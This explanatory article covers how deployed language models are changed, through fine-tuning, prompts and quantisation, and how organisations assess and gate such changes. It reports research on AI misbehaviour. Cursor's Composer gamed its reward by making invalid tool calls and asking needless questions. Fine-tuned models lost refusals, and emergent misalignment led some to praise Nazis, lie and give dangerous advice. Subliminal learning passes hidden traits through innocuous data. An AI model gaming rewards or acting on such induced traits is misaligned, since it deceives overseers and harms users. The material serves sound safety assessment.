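# Retraining and fine-tuning deployed AI models: assessing changes before release and controlling who may make them

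## What counts as changing a deployed model

A deployed AI model is one that people already rely on, for instance in a chatbot, a coding assistant or a customer-service system. Developers rarely leave such a model unchanged after release. They train it further on new data, rewrite the instructions that accompany each request, connect it to new tools, or compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Each of these changes can make the intended improvement and still alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. An organisation that runs a model therefore needs some idea of what a proposed change will do, and enforced rules about who may make it.

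Judging a change involves two versions of the model. The *current model* is the version now serving users. The *candidate model* is the retrained or fine-tuned version proposed as its replacement. Most of the useful questions about a candidate are about how it compares with the current model, such as whether it handles refunds better and whether it has become worse at anything else.

### Changes to the weights

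A large language model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers used in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate which word is likely to come next. To set the weights, a training program runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Facts and rules end up spread across many weights, so an engineer cannot open the file and edit a refund policy, for example, and usually cannot tell from the altered weights how the model's behaviour has changed.

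The most drastic option is full retraining, which starts again from random weights. In its first phase, *pre-training*, a model learns grammar, logical reasoning and common-sense knowledge from large collections of text, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Fine-tune LLMs*. *Continued pre-training* runs the same procedure on more text, starting from the existing weights. A hospital group might do this with several years of medical journals.

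Everything that comes later is called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to it, counting both further training for specific tasks and letting a model use more computing power as it answers. Much of a model's good conduct also comes from post-training, which *Post-training methods for language models* (Eyceoz and Stevens, 2025) describes as the step that makes a general model useful, safe and suited to a domain. A company that retrains the model changes the same weights that hold what the model learned earlier, which is one reason retraining has side effects.

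*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. A guide for customers who adapt models on Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Model customization*, lists the usual techniques:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and the desired response, and the model learns to imitate the responses.
- Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one.
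- Reinforcement learning needs no written answer. The model produces its own responses and a scoring system rewards the good ones. The scorer may be a program that checks whether code runs, or another model acting as judge.
- Distillation trains one model to reproduce what another, usually stronger, model knows.

Developers can also chain these, so a "fine-tuned model" may have several rounds of different training behind it.

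Full fine-tuning can alter every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For example, for a block of weights W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns (about 67 million numbers), LoRA could train two thin matrices, B (8,192 rows by 16 columns) and A (16 rows by 8,192 columns). The model then uses W + BA in place of W. B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. NVIDIA's *Customization Concepts* lists about 140 GB for each fully fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, and 100 to 500 MB for an adapter.

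Although the LoRA file is small, it can change every number in W, because the product BA has the same dimensions as W. LoRA also complicates record-keeping. NVIDIA's *About Fine-Tuning* explains that a LoRA job on NVIDIA's service attaches the adapter to the original model. The original file stays identical, so anyone who checks only that file will find no change.

### Changes that need no training

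Users never deal with weights alone. They deal with weights inside a good deal of other software, and Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, a study of what providers disclose about changes after release, sort the possible changes by where they happen. Model-layer changes touch the weights. System-layer changes affect the parts around them:

- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message;
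- the tools a model can call, such as a web search or a refund function;
- the documents that retrieval software looks up and pastes into the prompt;
- the filters that screen requests and answers, and the routing that decides which model receives a request.

Surface-layer changes are differences such as those between a company's public chatbot and the programming interface it sells to developers. Memory, the notes some assistants keep from one session to the next, also belongs in the system layer, though Abraham and Bucknall do not list it.

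These changes take little work. AWS advises customers to consider a better prompt or better retrieval before they train anything, which is good advice for many purposes. But someone can also change an assistant's behavior in an afternoon by editing a returns-policy page it consults, without thinking of the edit as a change to an AI system.

An adjustment counts as a change to a deployed system only if it persists. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that revise themselves, illustrates this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. A reminder to run the tests is a temporary adjustment if it is used for only one submission. If the system keeps the reminder in its prompt, the reminder affects every later task and counts as a change, even though the weights stay the same.

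Changes that involve no training can still make a deployed assistant worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints in spring 2026 about Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to three such changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to cut delays; it reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug discarded it on every later turn as well, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with that line, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3%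 drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Numerical compression, or *quantisation*, doesn't fit neatly into either group. It involves no training, but it changes the weights by rounding them to save memory. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of only sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Abraham and Bucknall count this as a model-layer change, and the measurements support them. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with their originals. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get round a model's refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% after compression. The compressed copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so the lower rate isn't clearly an improvement. Qwen2.5-3B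 moved the other way in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant answer to a harmful request. An automated judge found that the original carried on into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2%.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows that the usual check on a compressed model, whether it is still good at its job, can miss a loss of safety. In nine of 51 combinations of model and compression format, a standard quality score rose or stayed within two points of the original while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Both studies used small models, of around seven billion weights at most, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to the largest hosted systems. But the direction of the effect varies by model and conversion tool, which makes it hard to approve any compressed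 copy on general grounds, so each one should count as a candidate like any other.

The software and settings used to serve a model matter for the same reason. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure wraps OpenAI's models in a content filter that is absent from OpenAI's own service. Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. A model's identifier can also stay the same when the model changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the identifier "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months, so a business using that identifier would have received new models without changing its own code. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, argues that a new model may interpret an old prompt differently, so switching models should be treated as a full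 release.

For these reasons, "current model" has to mean an exact version of the weights together with the prompt, tools, data sources and serving settings used with it, rather than just a product name.

### One change from proposal to release

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant that answers questions about orders, refunds and accounts. The answers are mostly correct but long-winded, and the assistant hands too many routine cases to staff. The support team proposes supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 past conversations between customers and human agents. The assistant running today is the current model, and the fine-tuned version is the candidate.

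The change begins with a written request that states what should improve (shorter answers, fewer handovers) and what must not get worse (accuracy about refunds, protection of customers' data). The team then selects and cleans the 20,000 conversations, which will contain names and addresses, expired refund rules, and occasional promises that agents should not have made. It holds some of them back for testing. Training usually produces several saved versions, from which the team picks a candidate. Testers compare the candidate with the current model, and someone approves or rejects it. After approval, the company releases it to a small share of customers and then to everyone, while staff watch complaints and error rates. If something goes wrong, the company returns users to the previous version, which is called a *rollback*.

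A *release gate* is a point that a candidate cannot pass until it meets set conditions and a named person or body approves it. The obvious place for a gate is between testing and release, but gates can also be placed elsewhere.

An approval step can come before training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. The support company's reason for an early approval step is that it can easily delete a customer's address from a spreadsheet but not from a trained model.

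Another gate can stand between use by staff and use by the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure, which the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. An organisation can therefore withdraw permission after a candidate has passed a gate.

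A release can also have gates between its steps. The Australian government's *Statement 35*, a rule for agencies that deploy AI, requires a phased roll-out, for example by splitting traffic between the old version and the new one. It also requires change management, which typically includes an impact assessment, approvals and a recorded reason for the update. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes how this works for models that detect attacks on other AI systems. The team installs the new version in a test environment beside the current one and runs both on a chosen set of prompts. Threat analysts and the model's owners then study where the two differ. The decision to promote the new version also takes into account a *shadow run*, in which the new version processes real inputs but users do not see its outputs. The process takes several days to weeks.

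By contrast, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its live model, Composer, and releases a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and runs the result through automated test suites. If the tests show no significant regression, the new version goes live. No committee could deliberate over each version at that pace, so any human approval has to apply to the procedure rather than to each version.

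The procedure had gaps. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Because these calls carried no penalty, Composer learned to make them on tasks it would probably fail. Later, the reward made asking a clarifying question safer than attempting a risky edit, an incentive that makes the edit rate fall steeply if nobody intervenes. Monitoring caught this second problem, and Cursor changed the reward. A company that releases this often needs to monitor simple figures such as the edit rate, as well as run its tests before each release.

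A usable rollback restores the old weights together with the system prompt and documents that were tested with them. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) makes rollback a condition of every update, alongside reviewable evidence and gates that people can interpret. Suppose the support company rewrites its system prompt to suit the candidate model and updates its refund documents in the same week. If it then restores only the old weights, customers get a combination that nobody has tested.

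### Effects and permissions

The two problems from the start, what a change will do and who may make it, occur separately more often than one might expect. The people responsible for Claude Code added a word limit to its prompt after weeks of testing, and it still made the product worse. Stricter access rules would not have prevented this, because the change was authorised. Now suppose an engineer at the support company skips the approval queue and attaches a new adapter to the live assistant, and the adapter serves customers better. The company has still learned that anyone with that engineer's password can replace its assistant, and the next replacement might be worse.

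Assessing a change's effects and controlling who may make it also call for different kinds of evidence. Tests sample a few thousand of an unlimited number of possible situations, so they can reveal more or less about a change's effects but never everything. Permission is closer to a yes-or-no matter, because the serving system either accepts an unapproved model or rejects it.

Assessing changes and controlling who may make them both depend on the identity of the model. Test results justify a release only if the version that goes live is the one the testers examined. Abraham and Bucknall looked for proof of this at nine major providers. Seven published quantitative safety results, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. The obstacle does not seem to be technical. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version with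 a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files do. The support company can do the same internally by computing the hash when testing ends, recording it with the approval, and configuring the serving system to load only the version that matches. If the hash covers only the base weights, though, this check won't detect the engineer's adapter.

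## Why training on one task can change behaviour on others

The support company's 20,000 conversations deal with orders, refunds and accounts, and none of them shows the assistant what to do when somebody asks for help with a phishing email. Training on them may still change its response to that request, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

Let θ stand for all the weights and L for the model's error on the training examples. A basic training step moves the weights from θ to θ − α∇L, where the gradient ∇L lists how steeply the error rises with each weight, and the *learning rate* α sets the size of the step. Let B measure some other behaviour, such as the probability that the assistant refuses to write the phishing email. One small step changes B by roughly −α(∇B · ∇L). This change is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, and there is no general reason why they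 should be. Because L doesn't include B, nothing in the training corrects the drift.

The gradients depend on the model's weights, which testers can't work out from its answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that two models can give identical answers and still change differently after the same training step, although they demonstrated this on language models they had deliberately built to fail. The size of the side effects in ordinary fine-tuning has to be measured by experiment.

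### Weaker refusals and lost skills

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published early measurements in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how often it gave the worst grade.

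After one pass through Alpaca, that rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect, raising it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after, so the prompt can't explain the difference. Deliberate sabotage had a much larger effect, with ten explicitly harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But the Alpaca result is more of a problem for an ordinary company, because inspecting the data for harmful content would have found little to remove.

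Those models are now old, and two datasets are a small sample. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used 15 public benchmarks to compare fine-tunes that other people had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with the instruction-trained versions from Meta and Alibaba. Eight of the fine-tunes were derived from Llama-3.2-1B and four from Qwen3-1.7B. The average changes, in points on a 100-point scale, were as follows.

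| What the tests measured | Llama derivatives | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 4.9 worse | 0.7 better |
| Resisting requests for cyberattacks | 4.8 worse | 2.3 worse |
| Accepting harmless requests | 2.6 better | 20.1 worse |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 worse | 9.2 worse |

These averages don't describe fine-tunes in general, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe variants. They also counted Meta's original Llama-3.2-1B, which has had no instruction training, as one of the eight derivatives. Leaving it out reduces the average safety loss from 4.9 points to 3.1. One derivative, Vikhr-Instruct, resisted harmful requests better than Meta's own version.

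The loss of general ability is more consistent. All twelve models scored 0.6 to 16.9 points lower on knowledge and reasoning. Researchers call severe losses of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. They occur when training on a new task overwrites weights that an earlier task relied on. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small classifier that learns pairs of categories one after another. Under standard training, it forgets the earlier pairs as it learns the later ones.

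Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues sort the usual remedies for forgetting into three kinds. Replay mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training data. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old tasks, and parameter isolation changes only some of the weights. All three reduce forgetting, but none guarantees how well the model will still perform the old tasks. Their own method computes a region around the current weights in which performance on the old task provably stays above a chosen standard, then moves any update that falls outside the region back into it. They tested it on tasks such as digit recognition and hate-speech classification, which are very different from the open-ended work of a chat assistant.

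Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakens refusals. The model may forget how to refuse, as it forgets other skills, or the goals of being helpful and being harmless may conflict, so that a dataset full of helpful answers pushes the model towards complying with everything. Neither explains well why the Qwen derivatives became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning seems to disturb the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests, and whether refusals increase or decrease depends on the model and the data.

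### Emergent misalignment

A model with weakened refusals does harmful things when users ask for them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions, even when users don't ask for anything harmful.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe the original experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on Python tasks in which the assistant always supplied code with security holes, without being asked to and without warning the user. One task, reproduced in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), involves a profile form where users enter a biography, location and website. After this training, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

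How often it did so depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they produced interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how broad the effect was.

Two control datasets did not produce the effect in the original tests. One contained secure code, so training on code wasn't enough to cause it. In the other, the assistant wrote vulnerable code, but the user had given a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as testing a security scanner. Vulnerable code alone therefore wasn't enough either, and the effect seemed to depend on the assistant covertly giving it to a user who hadn't asked for it. The second control now looks less reliable, because Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on it did misbehave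 when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models. They collected 30 answers to each of the eight selected questions, and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-behaved answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
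|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code, the control in the middle column, did no harm to the two OpenAI models but accounts for about a third of Qwen3's total fall, so a study without this control would have overstated the effect of insecure code. Costa and Vicente also found no statistically detectable loss in any of the four models on a sample of MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, so a team that tested only knowledge would have approved all four.

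Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights, twice on secure code and twice on insecure code. They then asked the models to complete neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion weights, were significantly worse after training on insecure code in both runs. Three other models were significantly worse in one run, and seven in neither.

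This result depends heavily on the training data, so it doesn't show that smaller models are safe to fine-tune. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. Medical advice is closer in subject to questions about harm, so the training and the test overlap more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even with the smallest possible adapter. That description fits the medical result better than the code result.

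The results are also sensitive to how misalignment is scored and which training examples are used. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the misalignment rate shifts substantially when a different automated judge scores the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples appeared to undo misalignment almost at once, but that this effect depended largely on a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

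### Why bad code might lead to bad advice

In pre-training, a language model learns from text by and about all sorts of people, including villains. Post-training then makes it answer as a helpful assistant. One possible explanation is that training on deliberately insecure code, which is more typical of a malicious character than of a helpful one, strengthens patterns the model learned from malicious characters, and these patterns affect much more than code.

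Two studies provide direct evidence for such patterns. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. The feature that pushed GPT-4o most strongly towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found comparable features in four open models. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. A search of a million web documents for text that activated these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

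Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the whole model switches to an evil character. They averaged the original model's internal activity on the training prompts, then measured how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the closer a test prompt was to the average, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (the average correlation between distance and badness was −0.73). This pattern did not appear in a model that was only told to play an evil character. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

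The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Vetter and colleagues' interventions are good evidence that the features influence behaviour, and fine-tuning may strengthen them mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments support this reading. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

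A prompt's subject, like its format, can trigger misaligned answers. In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread as far as they do. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adds another factor from experiments on artificial tasks: misalignment spread further from tasks the original model had learned well than from tasks that were hard for it.

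### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that contain nothing a reader would recognise as that trait, whereas a careful reader could find the insecure code or the poisoned recipes. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

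Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues used distillation to transfer misalignment from one model to another, as well as a harmless preference for owls. The finding therefore matters to any team that trains on text written by another model.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights are the original weights plus a small shift δ. Its outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of how each output responds to each weight. If the student starts from the original weights and takes one step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs, its weights move by αJᵀJδ, where α is a positive number set by the step size. The dot product of this movement with δ is α|Jδ|², which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not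 away from it, even if the outputs are only numbers. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

This explains why transfer is strongest between copies of one model, but weaker transfer can also occur between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students from Pythia, a family of small research models, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and a different order of pre-training data, the share was 19% and the median increase was 0.8 points. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have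 different architectures, was similarly weak.

When a prompt gives the teacher its trait, the teacher's weights haven't changed, so the argument needs adapting. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt shifts the model's internal activity in a particular direction and that the student learns to reproduce the shift. In its experiments, the student didn't pick up traits that the researchers couldn't induce by adding such a direction, such as a fondness for raccoons or giraffes.

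Subliminal learning is easy to disrupt in some ways. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on data from a teacher that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that named ChatGPT. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in 0.9% with a prompt that named Qwen. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal in earlier work. Shuffling is not a reliable safeguard, though. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia.

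Nief and colleagues also found that the effect vanished under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues' results from November 2026 partly support this. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. But more data strengthened transfer under full fine-tuning too, and Tang and colleagues also achieved it with full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't necessary for it.

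Feng and colleagues found that small adapters and penalties on weight changes, both standard ways to limit forgetting, made the hidden trait pass more strongly. This makes it harder to find one training method that is safe in both respects. The support company avoids most of this problem by training on conversations written by its own staff. If it first had a copy of the assistant rewrite those conversations under some other system prompt, it would have to consider what else that prompt might pass on.

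### When side effects are small, and what reduces them

The most alarming results, such as assistants that praise Nazis, come from data that researchers designed to be bad. The two OpenAI models in Costa and Vicente's study kept their scores after training on secure code, and most of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models showed no emergent misalignment even after training on insecure code. A company that trains on competent, honest answers has more reason to worry about weaker refusals, excessive refusals and lost skills than about emergent misalignment.

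Stopping training early often helps to avoid misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved intermediate versions during training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 without significant misalignment. Of the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, five had a saved version that had learned at least 90% of the task without significant misalignment. Stopping early never worked that well for models trained on medical advice, which became misaligned after learning 39% of the task on average.

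OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave the researchers no intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. It varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tune and found no strong case of better behaviour at an equal or lower training error. Some of the benefit of gentler training may come from learning the bad data less thoroughly, which helps if those data are a few mistakes in an otherwise sound dataset but not if they are the task itself.

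Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data generally weakened safety more when learning rates were high and batches were small (few examples per step). Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-graded responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 refusals did no better, at 22.1%.

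In *inoculation prompting*, developers who can't remove an unwanted behaviour from the training data add an instruction that asks for it, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction. They then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on the insecure-code data, among others, and Schreiber and Goldstein report that it cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the added instruction could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning. Further training on good conversations had a similar weakness. After 10,000 of them, a model could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt looked like code.

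The support company's data have a mild version of the same problem, because they include promises that its agents should not have made. No experiment described here used errors that small and rare, so it's hard to say whether training on them would affect the model's behaviour on anything beyond refunds. Deleting those conversations before training takes little effort and avoids the risk.

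## Deciding how much review a change needs

Harmless-looking training data can weaken a model's refusals, and one added line in a prompt made Claude Code worse, so an organisation can't safely assume a change is minor. It also can't fully review every change. The support company may edit its prompt several times a week, and Cursor releases new weights as often as every five hours. Organisations therefore sort proposed changes into levels of review. A *material change* is one large or risky enough, under a stated rule, to require a fuller review.

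The support company could use three levels:

- **Level 1:** A colleague checks the change, and the candidate has to pass a set of *regression tests*, which are fixed tests that the company reruns after each change to find what has become worse.
- **Level 2:** Testers from outside the proposing team compare the candidate with the current model, including on subjects that the change was not meant to affect. The company then releases it in stages.
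- **Level 3:** The company assesses the whole system again as if it were new, including how people could misuse it and what its mistakes could cost. A senior manager decides.

The company has to choose a review level before it tests the candidate model, and preferably before training, so it needs triggers it can check early. If the tests go badly, it can move the change up a level.

### Training compute and data

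A company can estimate the amount of computation in a training run before it starts, which makes compute a convenient trigger for extra review. The EU's AI Act requires the *provider* of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

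Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. When a company retrains all of a model's weights, the number of weights cancels out, so the threshold is about a third of the original training data. Suppose the support company's model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the 20,000 conversations average 1,000 tokens each and the company trains on them three times, the total is 60 million tokens, or 0.0004% of the original. The company would need about 83,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

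If a company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk. None of this applies to later training by the original provider, which the Commission treats as part of the same model's lifecycle.

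The compute threshold determines who has legal duties, but it would be a poor guide to how much testing a change needs. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. Adding a new prompt or tool uses no training compute.

The type of data is a better guide for reviewers. The company could require Level 2 whenever the training data come from a new source, contain personal information or include text written by another model, which may carry hidden traits. But familiar types of data can still cause problems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, describes a hiring tool that a company periodically retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The tool's accuracy may shift between demographic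 groups even though the data are of the same kind each time.

### Changes of purpose

The AI Act has stricter rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system must first carry out a *conformity assessment* to demonstrate that it meets the Act's requirements. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a later change is a *substantial modification* if all of the following are true:

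- The system is already on the market or in use.
- The change was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly approves some changes to medical devices in advance.

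In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the retailer makes a substantial modification if it only lowers the shortlist cut-off using a setting the vendor provides, because this involves no new code or data but changes who gets an interview.

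Whether a change needs reassessment can also depend on how the provider wrote its first assessment. If the provider planned for a newer version of the underlying language model in that assessment, switching to it may not require a new one. CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad definition saves work later, but it is a useful safeguard only if the provider has evidence about the changes it covers.

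A change to one system can make another riskier, even if the second system's purpose stays the same. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system was validated with the old estimates, so it may now work less well even though nobody has changed it.

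General-purpose assistants are even harder to judge because they usually have no initial assessment to compare against. Personnel staff might first ask an assistant to summarise CVs and later ask it to compare candidates. CERRE considers it unclear at what point such use would make their employer the provider of a high-risk system.

As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the definition of substantial modification or Article 43(4). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The one-third threshold is the Commission's non-binding interpretation of those rules.

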